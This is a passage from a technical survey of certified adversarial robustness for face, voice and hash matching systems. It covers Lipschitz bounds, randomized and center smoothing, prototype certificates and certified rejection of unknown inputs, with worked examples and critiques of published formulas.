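All of these radii are distances between embeddings, but an attacker changes images. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) converts them to distances between images. If a decision tolerates an embedding shift of ε and the network has Lipschitz constant L, the image can change by up to ε/L without changing the decision. If L is 10, the stranger's 0.05 becomes 0.005. Without a bound on L, an arbitrarily small change to the image could move the embedding arbitrarily far, so the 0.05 would not guarantee any radius for images. The paper's training method penalises violations of the desired L at noisy copies of the training data, which makes a small L more likely but does not prove that the bound holds for a new image.

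Even a proven bound on the network may not be enough, because most systems then rescale the network's output z to the unit vector z/‖z‖. Lengthening or shortening z does not change this unit vector, but the effect of a small sideways movement is divided by ‖z‖. The local Lipschitz constant of this step is therefore 1/‖z‖, which is small for long vectors and large for short ones. A shift of 0.1 can turn a vector of length 2 by at most 2.9 degrees, but it can turn a vector of length 0.2 by up to 30 degrees. Because z can in principle be arbitrarily short, no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

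A nearest-template classifier avoids this difficulty. Rescaling z divides all its scores by the same positive number without changing their order, so a developer can compute the certificate from the unscaled vector. With a threshold, the length of z still matters, because the rule z·t/‖z‖ ≥ τ is equivalent to z·t ≥ τ‖z‖, and an attacker can change both z·t and ‖z‖. Accordingly, Paik and colleagues found that the certified radius of their face system is proportional to the length of the unscaled vector.

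*LipSim* avoids dividing by small numbers by projecting z onto the unit ball, which shortens vectors longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves the others unchanged. This projection never moves two points further apart, so if the score is the plain inner product, a small change in z changes the score only slightly. However, a short vector cannot score high against any other vector, even one pointing in the same direction.

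### Votes need labels

Randomized smoothing counts votes for class labels, and *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) applies it in the same form to voices. An embedding network outputs several hundred real numbers instead of a label. If a developer runs 100,000 noisy copies of an input through it, practically every output will be different, so no output wins the vote, and pA, the probability used to compute the radius in the classifier proof, is close to zero.

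A perceptual hash has a finite number of values, but treating each value as a class hardly helps. With Apple's NeuralHash, which outputs 96 bits, a vote would count two codes that differ by one bit as different answers, while a matcher that tolerates differences in 20% of the bits would treat codes 19 bits apart as the same image.

Developers can average the embeddings instead of voting, as Pautov and colleagues did. The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, and it gets shorter as the noise scatters them more. Two perpendicular unit vectors, for example, average to a vector of length 0.71. Rescaling a short average to length 1 would magnify small movements again, so Korzh and colleagues leave it unscaled. But an unscaled average scores lower against the template than a single embedding pointing the same way, so a threshold chosen for single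 embeddings is too high.

### One more person in the gallery

A classifier's list of rival classes never changes, but a gallery changes whenever somebody enrols.

Suppose a probe scores 0.60 against its owner's template and 0.10 against the only other template, which is perpendicular to the owner's. The nearest-template radius, again measured between embeddings, is 0.5/√2, or 0.35. Then the owner's sister enrols. Her template has a cosine of 0.8 with the owner's, so the two are 0.63 apart, and the probe scores 0.55 against hers. The radius falls to 0.05/0.63, or 0.08, although the probe, the network and the owner's template have not changed. If the probe had scored 0.62 against the sister's template, the system would now return the wrong name.

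*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proves that adding labels can only shrink the margin between the chosen class and its best rival. The paper applies this rule in reverse, with a system that first decides on a broad group, such as male or female speakers, and then chooses among fewer names. For female speakers, it reports that this raised the average radius from 0.123 to 0.255 with noise of σ = 0.025. These figures look too large, because 0.255 is about ten times σ and certifying a radius that large would take an impractical number of noisy copies. The direction of the change still follows from the rule.

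A larger gallery can also weaken the statistics. Korzh and colleagues have to estimate the distance from the noisy recording to every enrolled speaker's template, and each estimate may fail with probability α. For K speakers, they give the overall chance of an error as

1 − (1 − α)^(K+1)

With their default settings of 1,118 speakers and α = 0.001, the formula gives a failure rate of 67%. The true rate is probably far lower, since the estimates are cautious, but the formula does not support the 0.1% that a reader might expect from the value of α. This is easy to fix by setting α to one in a million, which lowers the figure to 0.1%. Korzh and colleagues found that changing α between 0.01 and 0.0001 had little effect on their results.

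A new enrolment affects open-set rejection, because a stranger whom the system used to reject may score above the threshold against the new template. One-to-one verification is unaffected because it does not use other people's templates.

### Treating the enrolled people as classes

One early response was to turn recognition back into closed-set classification. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wanted to certify speaker identification. They describe the conventional system as Siamese, meaning that one network embeds both the unknown recording and a set of known ones, and the system returns the name attached to the nearest known recording. They judged this design unsuited to randomized smoothing because it outputs a name without a probability. Instead, they trained a small conventional network for 1,172 speakers, with a final softmax that turns logits into class probabilities.

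Smoothing only counts labels and needs no probabilities from the base classifier, so the reason Chandrasekaran and colleagues give does not hold. With a fixed set of known recordings, the Siamese system returns one name from a fixed list, so they could have counted votes over those names. Korzh and colleagues later tried ordinary class-based smoothing with a fixed set of speakers, which gave larger certified radii than their own method of averaging embeddings.

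With either design, the guarantee only covers the choice among known speakers. The softmax network has no output for a new customer until someone retrains it. The Siamese system can add a speaker more easily, but doing so changes the classifier and its certificates. Neither can reject a voice as unknown, so a stranger is matched to one of the 1,172 speakers, and the certificate may show that this wrong answer is very stable. Results on a fixed list may also overstate how robust a system will be when it has to deal with strangers. *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing face recognition, found open-set systems more vulnerable than closed-set ones under several types of attack.

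Chandrasekaran and colleagues' certificate also does not directly cover changes to the sound itself. Their network takes features computed from the recording as input, and they added the noise to those features. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that smoothing certifies robustness in the space where the developer adds the noise. A radius for features can look numerically favourable without certifying robustness to changes in the waveform, which an attacker with a loudspeaker or an audio file controls.

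### "Match" and "no match" as two classes

A good reply to most of these objections is that, for a fixed template t and threshold τ, the match decision is itself a closed-set classifier f. It gives every image x one of two labels, "match" if s(x, t) ≥ τ and "no match" otherwise. Cohen and colleagues' two-outcome radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), therefore applies to the majority decision of f. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Double Down on Defense* to protect perceptual hashes, and certified radii of about 0.3.

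A vote over noisy copies can choose between the two labels without logits. The rescaling and the threshold are both inside f, so a score that crosses the threshold counts as a change of label, and the network's Lipschitz constant does not matter. The other people in the gallery do not matter either. Korzh and colleagues say that their method cannot certify verification, which is true of their two-template formula but not of smoothing in general.

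Lipschitz certificates carry over in a similar way. The score s replaces one logit, and a fixed threshold τ replaces the other. Because only the score can change, the factor √2 disappears and the radius is |s − τ|/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the score. Paik and colleagues proved that a 1-Lipschitz network is sufficient for certified face verification, as it is for classifiers, but they needed a new proof to handle angles.

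Developers can therefore reuse the classifier techniques, but they have to compute a new certificate for each match decision because each template gives a different f. Even for one person, the guarantee covers only one photograph or recording. Korzh and colleagues point out that it does not extend to another genuine recording by the same speaker. Image classifiers have the same limitation, but their test images show the classes that the system will meet later, whereas the people who will use a phone or a bank's app are not in any test set.

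The sampling takes a lot of computation. For each pair, Sun, Kim and colleagues compare 100 noisy versions to choose the likely answer and another 5,000 to estimate its probability. They add noise to both images, so one certified decision takes 10,200 runs of the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the computation needed for smoothing as potentially prohibitive and wasteful, since most inputs are clean. It proposes a guarantee that needs less computation but allows certification to fail for a small, controlled share of inputs. This seems a poor fit for access control, where an attacker can look for the pairs on which certification fails.

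If a system adds noise only to the probe, it can search a large gallery by computing the noisy embeddings once and comparing them with every template. The chances of a wrong certificate add up over the comparisons. Suppose the total failure probability must be 0.1% for a gallery of 727,975 images, the size that NIST used in its evaluation. With σ = 0.1 and 5,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that the system can certify falls only from 0.299 for a single comparison to 0.265.

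Rare errors are a harder problem. The majority vote is a new matcher with its own false match and false non-match rates, and a threshold chosen for the original system does not control them. Sun, Kim and colleagues tested each hash on 2,000 pairs of unrelated images, and five of the eight protected hashes produced no false matches. Even if the pairs were independent, this would show only that the false match rate is below about 0.15%. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million pairs without a false match, each with its own vote.

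The certified radius does not reveal false matches. One of the eight hashes matched every unrelated pair in the test, with and without the protection. Genuine pairs under that hash still had an average certified radius of 0.299, the highest that 5,000 samples allow.

Sun, Kim and colleagues state their guarantee for an attacker who changes only the new image. Because they add noise to both images, their proof also covers changes to the reference image, as long as √(a² + b²) is below the certified radius, where a and b are the lengths of the two changes. With a radius of 0.3, an attacker could change each image by up to 0.21 without affecting the decision. The proof requires the system to keep the reference image, but a phone or a bank may store only the template. If the system adds noise only to the new image, the certificate treats the template as fixed, so an attacker who gets an altered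 photograph accepted at enrolment can then obtain certified matches against it.

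## Certificates for distances and embeddings, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers developed certificates for decisions that depend on distances instead of class scores. The earliest covered distances between raw inputs, and later ones covered the embeddings of deep networks. Some of these certificates apply to nearest-neighbour systems, where stored examples represent each class, so a developer can add a class after training without adding an output to the model.

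### Nearest neighbours under a learned distance

A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps a set of labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, certified classifiers of this kind that use a distance learned from data. Their distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

d_M(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)

where training sets the matrix M. It equals the squared straight-line distance after a linear map has stretched, shrunk or rotated the inputs. The inputs are raw pixel values or measurements, with no neural network in between.

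The proof starts with three points: the input x, a stored example x⁺ of the same class and a stored example x⁻ of another class. It asks how far an attacker must move x before it is as close to x⁻ as to x⁺. When we write out the two distances for x + δ, the terms that are quadratic in δ cancel. The boundary is therefore flat, and the shortest harmful change goes straight towards it. Its length is

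(d_M(x, x⁻) − d_M(x, x⁺)) / (2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖₂)

For Euclidean distance, M is the identity matrix, and the formula gives the distance from x to the plane halfway between x⁺ and x⁻.

A real classifier stores many examples. To change the label, the attacker must bring x closer to some example of another class, a rival, than to every example of x's own class. For each rival, the change to x must be at least as long as the largest of the lengths computed against the same-class examples. The smallest of these values over all rivals is a certified radius. Wang and colleagues extend the rule to a vote among several neighbours. For a single neighbour, they also compute the exact size of the smallest change that alters the label by solving a small optimisation problem for each rival, and they use the quick bound to skip most of these problems.

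The formula also shows how a distance that separates classes well can be fragile. Take x = (0, 0), x⁺ = (−1, 0) and x⁻ = (2, 0.3). Under the ordinary distance, the two squared distances differ by 3.09 and the radius is 0.51. If training stretches the second coordinate by a factor of ten, the squared distances differ by 12, but the radius falls to 0.20 because a small change in that coordinate now moves x a long way. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) also argues that a wide margin between distances may still leave a metric sensitive to small changes in a single input. It proposes enlarging the ball around each training example within which the label of the nearest neighbour stays the same.

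Wang and colleagues trained M to increase the radius directly and compared the result with established methods on six datasets. The table gives the error of single-neighbour classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). An input counts as an error at radius 1.0 if some change of length at most 1.0 makes the classifier wrong.

| Distance | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, radius 1.0 | Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1.0 |
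|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 3.3% | 27.4% | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Neighbourhood components analysis | 2.5% | 45.2% | 11.6% | 83.4% |
| Large margin nearest neighbour | 3.2% | 99.9% | 14.2% | 99.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.4% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 56.8% |

The two older learning methods slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images but made the classifier much less robust than it was with the ordinary distance. Recognition systems may have the same problem, since developers also train them to separate identities by a wide margin.

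The exact calculation is too slow for a vote among 11 neighbours, so the error can only be bounded. On MNIST at radius 1.0, it lies between 7.7%, the share of images on which an attack succeeded, and 27.6%, the share the certificate left unproved.

Wang and colleagues left deep metric learning to future work. In a face system, the flat boundary is in embedding space, so certifying a radius around the image also requires a bound on how much the network's embedding can change when the image changes.

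### A ball that holds half of the outputs

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds how far a model's output can move when its input is perturbed. The method works for almost any kind of output, including vectors, images and sets, and needs only a distance d between outputs. Given an input x and a perturbation limit ε₁, it computes a number ε₂ such that no perturbation of length up to ε₁ moves the output by more than ε₂.

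Like randomized smoothing, the method runs the base function f on many noisy copies of x. Instead of taking a vote, it returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a radius R so large that the ball of radius R around the original centre would still contain more than half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation of length ε₁. By Cohen and colleagues' formula for shifted Gaussian noise, the ball must contain 84% of the outputs at x if ε₁ = σ, and 97.7% if ε₁ = 2σ.
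2. Now perturb the input. The new centre belongs to the smallest ball that contains half of the new outputs. Its radius is at most R, because the ball from step 1 also contains half of them.
3. One ball contains more than half of the new outputs and the other at least half, so they share at least one point. Their centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein pick the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. A ball around this point needs at most twice the best possible radius, and the bound grows from 2R to 3R.

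One of their experiments tested face detection, the stage before recognition in which a detector draws a box around the face. They used a ready-made detector called MTCNN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For perturbation limits from 0.1 to 0.5, with σ set to half the limit, the median guaranteed overlap between the boxes for the original and altered images was at least 80%. The median was taken over 50 test images, so the guarantee may be weaker for up to half of them. Each certificate took one to three minutes to compute and had up to a 1% chance of being wrong.

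The ratio of perturbation to noise in this test was close to the highest at which the procedure works. After allowances for sampling error, the ball had to contain about 99.95% of the 10,000 sampled outputs, and a slightly higher ratio would have raised the required share above 100%.

The ball has an advantage over an average when outputs are unbounded, because a single extreme output can shift an average by any amount but has no effect on a ball that only has to contain half of the outputs. Embeddings of length one are never more than 2 apart, so this protection adds little for them, and their average is much easier to analyse.

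### How fast an averaged embedding can move

Two papers from 2022 certify averaged embeddings: Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, and the few-shot learning paper by Pautov and colleagues. Both replace the embedding network f with

g(x) = the average of f(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ

and both prove that if every f(x) has length one, g has the Lipschitz constant

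L = √(2/(πσ²)) ≈ 0.80/σ

With σ = 0.25, for example, a change of length 0.1 in the image moves the averaged embedding by at most 0.32. Kumar and Goldstein cite an earlier result that averages of bounded vector outputs have a bounded Lipschitz constant, so the idea was not entirely new in 2022.

Pautov and colleagues' proof considers an attacker who changes the image in a direction v, where v has length one. The rate at which g then moves is the length of

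(1/σ²) · the average of f(x + ε)(ε·v)

Since f(x + ε) always has length one, this is at most the average of |ε·v| divided by σ². The product ε·v is the component of the noise along v, a single normal variable with standard deviation σ no matter how many pixels the image has. Its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), and dividing by σ² gives L.

The constant depends on neither the size of the image nor the number of values in the embedding. A cruder proof that used the length of the whole noise vector instead of its component along v would give a constant about 180 times larger for a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels.

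Wu and colleagues reached the same constant by comparing two clouds of noisy copies, one around an image x and one around an image y. Where the clouds overlap, the same embeddings contribute equally to both averages. The averages can therefore differ only because of the parts that do not overlap, which gives

‖g(x) − g(y)‖₂ ≤ 2(2Φ(‖x − y‖₂ / 2σ) − 1)

This bound rises at the rate 0.80/σ for small changes, then flattens out and never exceeds 2. Wu and colleagues also give a one-dimensional function that reaches the bound, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions about f.

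### Retrieving an image of the right class

Wu and colleagues applied their bound to image retrieval, in which a system searches a gallery for the image most similar to a query. They certify that the nearest gallery image belongs to the same class as the query. An attack may change which image is nearest, as long as the new image belongs to that class.

The certificate uses a margin m, which is the distance from the query to the nearest gallery image of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest one of the right class. If the query's embedding moves by less than m/2, the right-class image gets less than m/2 farther away and every wrong-class image gets less than m/2 closer, so an image of the right class stays in front. Combining this with the bound on g gives the certified radius

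r = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + m/8)

The margin cannot exceed 2, so the radius is at most 1.35σ. With the simpler constant L, it would be at most 1.25σ. Within the range that retrieval can certify, the curved bound therefore increases the radius by at most 8%, although Wu and colleagues stress that it is much tighter than the straight line for larger perturbations.

Voting can certify up to about 3.8σ with 100,000 noisy copies, because the Φ⁻¹ lemma gives a larger radius when the noisy outputs agree closely. L stays the same however closely they agree, because it has to cover the worst case for every image. This helps explain why voting gave Korzh and colleagues larger radii than averaging.

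The system has to estimate g from samples, so it subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the measured margin. With the settings in Wu and colleagues' experiments (100,000 noisy copies, 128 numbers per embedding and a failure probability of 1%), their formula gives an allowance of about 0.07. Increasing the embedding to 512 numbers would barely change the allowance.

The number of wrong-class images in the gallery does not affect the allowance either. The proof needs an accurate distance estimate only for the truly nearest one. Errors in the others can only lower the smallest measured distance, which makes the certificate more conservative. Korzh and colleagues' formula, by contrast, adds up a chance of error for every enrolled speaker.

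The main experiment used Online-Products, a set of 120,053 product photographs. Wu and colleagues trained on 11,318 classes of products and tested on 1,000 others, so the certificates covered classes that the network had never seen. Each test used noise of σ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. More noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered the share of queries retrieved correctly. Training on noisy images helped at every noise level.

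The number of samples also mattered. With σ = 1, the allowance for sampling error left 14% of the correctly retrieved images without a certificate when 10,000 noisy copies were used per image, and about 4% when 100,000 were used.

Computing one averaged embedding from 100,000 copies took about three minutes on a graphics card. The proof compares averaged embeddings with each other, so the system must also compute one for each gallery image. For a gallery of 727,975 images, the size that NIST used, that would take the same card about four years. The system has to process the gallery only once, but three minutes per query would still be far too slow for a border gate.

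### Classes with one or five examples

Pautov and colleagues worked on few-shot learning, in which a system must recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. The system averages the embeddings of a class's examples into a template, which they call a prototype, and assigns an input to the class with the nearest template. Enrolment in a recognition system works similarly.

Let c₁ be the template nearest to the averaged embedding g(x), and c₂ another template. The points that are equally far from both form a flat boundary, as in Wang and colleagues' proof. The distance from g(x) to this boundary is

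γ = (‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

An attacker has to move the embedding by at least γ to make c₂ the nearest template. Dividing by L gives the certified radius for the image:

r = γ/L ≈ 1.25σγ

This boundary distance is at least the m/2 in Wu and colleagues' rule and is usually larger. For instance, if c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and g(x) is half of c₁, the boundary distance is 0.35, while m/2 is 0.31.

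Pautov and colleagues' preprint gives a different formula for γ, with 2‖c₂ − c₁‖² in the denominator. The square appears in the theorem and in the pseudocode, but it does not follow from the paper's own proof. Near the end, the proof states that

2(c₂ − c₁)·Δ = ‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²

where Δ is a shift of length γ in the direction of c₂ − c₁. The left side therefore equals 2γ‖c₂ − c₁‖, without a square. Wang and colleagues' formula for the ordinary distance leads to the same result.

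The extra factor makes the radius too large whenever the templates are less than 1 apart. Suppose they are 0.5 apart and g(x) lies on the line between them, 0.1 from c₁. The boundary is halfway, at 0.25, so the embedding can move by 0.15 before the decision changes. The printed formula gives 0.30, but moving that far toward c₂ would put the embedding past the boundary and 0.1 from c₂. For templates of length one, a distance below 1 means an angle below 60 degrees, so the error would affect people who look alike. When the templates are more than 1 apart, the printed radius is valid but smaller than necessary. The published accuracy curves are wrong only if the experiments used the formula as printed.

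The procedure has a second problem, which correcting the denominator does not solve. It computes the boundary distance only for the two templates nearest to g(x), but the nearest boundary may be the one between the first template and a third. Suppose three templates of length one have inner products of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25 with g(x). The second template is 0.4 away from the first, and the third is 1.4 away from the first.

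| Rival template | Inner product with g(x) | Distance from the first template | Distance from g(x) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.18 |

The procedure would return 0.50, although a shift of 0.18 can change the decision. The fix is to compute the distance for every rival and keep the smallest, as Hu and colleagues do for classifiers. Wu and colleagues' m/2 rule does not have this problem, because it holds for all rivals at once.

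### Estimating a distance from noisy samples

The radius depends on the distance from g(x) to each template, but the system can only sample f(x + ε). Averaging the distances from the samples to a template gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of the noisy embeddings equal a unit vector u, the other half equal a perpendicular unit vector v, and the template lies at their average. The distance from g(x) to the template is zero, but every sample is about 0.71 away from it.

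Pautov and colleagues solve this with pairs of independent samples. They subtract the template c from both and take the inner product. In the example, the result is 0.5 when the two samples are equal and −0.5 when they differ, so the average is zero, as it should be. In general, the average of

(f(x + ε) − c)·(f(x + ε′) − c)

is exactly ‖g(x) − c‖², because ε and ε′ are independent. The actual procedure uses averages of whole batches in place of single samples. It starts with batches of 1,000 and draws more until the confidence intervals show which template is nearest. If 500,000 samples are not enough, it abstains.

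They tested a small network with 512-dimensional embeddings on 500 images from each of three datasets. None of the test classes had appeared in training. The table shows how often the procedure abstained when each confidence interval had a failure probability of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Training classes | Test classes | Abstained, one example per class | Abstained, five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
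| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 100 | 100 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-FS | 64 | 20 | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| *mini*ImageNet | 64 | 20 | 2.2% | 2.9% |

According to the paper, the chance that a radius is too large grows with the number of classes and is about 0.6% for five classes. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 samples. On the bird photographs, computing a certificate took an average of 0.04 seconds with batches of 1,000 and 4.7 seconds with batches of 100,000. Both times are much shorter than the three minutes in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but the network had only four convolutional layers, while theirs had 50 layers.

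Pautov and colleagues also attacked the smoothed network, first with a single gradient step and then with 20 smaller ones. The 20-step attack did more damage, especially for larger perturbations, but the network still performed well. They take this as a sign that smoothed embeddings may be much more robust in practice than the certificates guarantee. A stronger attack might narrow the gap between observed and certified robustness, since 20 steps is a modest number.

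### Known references and no match threshold

The main advance for recognition systems was that certificates no longer needed a logit for each class. Wu and colleagues and Pautov and colleagues certified decisions about classes that were absent from training. However, both systems still assume that the right class is among the references. Pautov and colleagues' system, like the closed-set speaker systems, cannot reject an input as unknown. Wu and colleagues' margin is undefined unless the gallery contains at least one image of the query's class.

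Kumar and Goldstein bound how far the output moves from its original position, so they do not need a set of references. But they do not connect this bound to a decision about whether two inputs match.

The missing step is short for averaged embeddings. For a fixed template t of length one, the score g(x)·t also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80/σ, so the threshold radius |s − τ|/L becomes

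1.25σ|g(x)·t − τ|

With σ = 0.25, a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.30, this is about 0.09. None of the four papers certifies this kind of threshold decision or reports how often its system would accept a stranger.

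## Certifying that an unknown input is rejected

An open-set system has to reject strangers, even if someone has altered a stranger's image to get it accepted. Since 2020, researchers have developed certificates for rejection in a related field, out-of-distribution detection. An out-of-distribution input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, such as a photograph of a chimpanzee given to a network whose ten classes include no apes. The detector usually rejects an input if the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is below a threshold.

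### A ceiling on confidence

A closed-set certificate keeps the right class ahead of the others. An unknown input has no right class, and it does not matter which class is ahead as long as none gets a high probability. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore bound the confidence over the whole neighbourhood of an unknown image. For each pair of classes k and l, interval bound propagation gives a number uₖₗ that the logit difference fₖ − fₗ cannot exceed under any allowed change δ. The probability of class k then satisfies

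pₖ(x + δ) ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−uₖₗ))

where the sum runs over all classes l other than k. The largest of these values over all k is a ceiling on the confidence.

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed any other by more than 1, the ceiling on softmax confidence is 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%. If the differences can reach 3, the ceiling is 69%. The calculation must compare 90 ordered pairs of classes, rather than the nine needed for a closed-set certificate, because any class could become the most likely one. For one chimpanzee photograph, the ceiling was 22.7% for all changes of up to 0.01 per colour value, or about two and a half of the 256 levels.

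Bitterwolf and colleagues' training method, GOOD, lowers this ceiling for a large collection of unrelated images while teaching the network its normal task. They measure the result with the AUC, the percentage of known–unknown image pairs in which the known image gets the higher confidence. Random guessing gives 50%. The guaranteed AUC replaces each unknown image's confidence with its ceiling, so no attack on the unknown images can push the AUC below it. None of the test sets below were used in training.

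| Known classes | Unknown images | Largest change per value | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Photographs | 0.3 | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% |

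Accuracy on the known classes changed little. It fell from 99.4% to 98.7% on digits, rose slightly on house numbers and stayed at 90.1% on CIFAR-10. An interval-trained classifier with certificates for known images reached only 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at a slightly smaller perturbation. GOOD can avoid most of this loss of accuracy because it does not certify known images. An attacker may still get a known image rejected, which would be evasion in a recognition system.

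For the CIFAR-10 row, Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of each batch, because some of the unrelated images showed the ten known classes and penalising high confidence on all of them also lowered confidence on known images. Applying the penalty to the whole batch raised the guaranteed AUC to 54.2% but reduced the ordinary AUC to 70.0%.

### A separate certified discriminator

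GOOD needs a fairly shallow network, because interval bounds become loose with depth. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by leaving the classifier uncertified. Their method, ProoD, adds a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q(x) that an image belongs to the known classes at all. The combined probability of class y among K classes is

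p(y|x) = q(x)·c(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K

where c(y|x) is the classifier's own answer. When q is close to zero, every class gets about 1/K, whatever the classifier answers. Since c(y|x) is never above 1, the confidence cannot exceed

(K − 1)/K · q_max + 1/K

where q_max is the discriminator's highest possible output in the neighbourhood. For ten classes and q_max = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.28. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, and it has a single output, so the classifier can be as deep as the developer likes.

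On CIFAR-10, ProoD kept the ordinary accuracy of 95.0%. With house numbers as the unknown images, the AUC was 98.3% and the guaranteed AUC was 53.3%. The guaranteed AUC against house numbers dropped to 19.7% with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred known classes. On nine types of animals from ImageNet, the guaranteed AUC was 57.5% against flowers and 65.7% against cars. All these tests allowed changes of up to 0.01 per colour value.

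The attacks in ProoD reduced the AUC to within 1.4 points of the guarantee, so better certification software could raise the guarantee by at most that much. Any larger improvement would have to come from a more robust model.

The AUC covers all thresholds, but a system in use has only one. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested, including their own, could usefully bound the share of altered unknown images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. Franco, Korth and colleagues later measured this bound for several methods on CIFAR-10 in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Averaged over test sets that included pure noise, the bound was 72% for GOOD and 100% for ProoD, and a bound of 100% guarantees nothing. A face system with a target of one false match in a million would need a far stronger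 guarantee.

### Protecting known and unknown inputs at once

A recognition system has to resist both impersonation and evasion. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested whether one detector could certify its decisions on both known and unknown images. They studied Dirichlet models, which output a positive number for each class instead of a single list of probabilities. These numbers are roughly counts of supporting examples. Outputs of 90, 5 and 5 indicate strong evidence for the first class, while 1, 1 and 1 indicate almost no evidence about the input.

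Kopetzki and colleagues turned this into a two-label decision, "known" or "unknown", by putting a threshold on the model's uncertainty. They applied randomized smoothing to this decision, using CIFAR-10 images as the known inputs and images of house numbers as the unknown ones. The table gives the share of images that each smoothed detector labelled correctly with a certificate, for three of the four models.

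| Model and training | Noise σ | Known images certified | Unknown images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| PriorNet, ordinary | 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| PostNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 23.6% | 99.3% |
| PostNet, ordinary | 0.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| PostNet, noisy images | 0.1 | 63.3% | 93.4% |
| DDNet, noisy images | 0.1 | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| DDNet, noisy images | 0.5 | 80.5% | 45.1% |

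At σ = 0.5, ordinary PostNet labelled every image "unknown", likely because heavy noise pushes the uncertainty of known and unknown images past the threshold in the same direction. Its decisions on known images were therefore all wrong, yet all of them were certified, with an average radius of 1.30. Training on noisy images reduced the imbalance between known and unknown images for most models, but no setting did equally well on both.

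Certifying that unknown inputs are rejected conflicts with certifying that known inputs are accepted, partly because both guarantees depend on the same threshold. A detector with threshold τ has the same certified radius as a match decision, |s − τ|/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the score s. For an accepted known input with score s and a rejected unknown input with score s′, the two radii add up to (s − s′)/L, which does not depend on τ. Raising the threshold therefore increases the radius for the rejected input and reduces the radius for the accepted input by the same amount. To increase both, a developer has to widen the gap between the scores or reduce L.

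### Scores with a bounded slope

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) fixes L at 1 and trains a network to estimate how far an input is from the edge of the region that the known data occupy, positive inside and negative outside. If the score is −0.2 and the threshold is 0, every change with an L2 norm below 0.2 leaves the input rejected. Training needs no examples of unknown inputs, because the method generates its own points just outside the region.

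Béthune and colleagues tested the method by treating one handwritten digit as known and the other nine as unknown. The average AUC was 95.5%. The certified AUC, which here allows attacks on both known and unknown images, was 89.9% at a radius of 16/255 and 57.5% at 72/255. On CIFAR-10, the method barely worked even without an attack, with an AUC of 57.4%. With cats as known and dogs as unknown, the AUC was about 55%. They attribute this to measuring the distance between images pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

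Smoothing can also bound a confidence score. Franco and colleagues derived such a bound and reported a guaranteed AUC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes, but this figure is not a true worst case. Their theorem applies only when one class has more than half of the smoothed probability, and they gave all other images a score of 0, as if the detector were certain to reject them. They also used the upper bound for known images, which can overstate the confidence scores of those images.

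The Φ⁻¹ lemma for smoothed classifiers from Salman and colleagues would avoid the restriction. If the smoothed confidence is p, a change of length r to the input can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), whatever the value of p. With p = 0.3, σ = 0.12 and r = 0.05, the bound is 0.46.

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024), which applies smoothing to the inspection of manufactured parts, warns that strong noise can hide the defects the detector should find. Strong noise could also hide the small differences between two similar faces.

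### Work in 2025 and 2026

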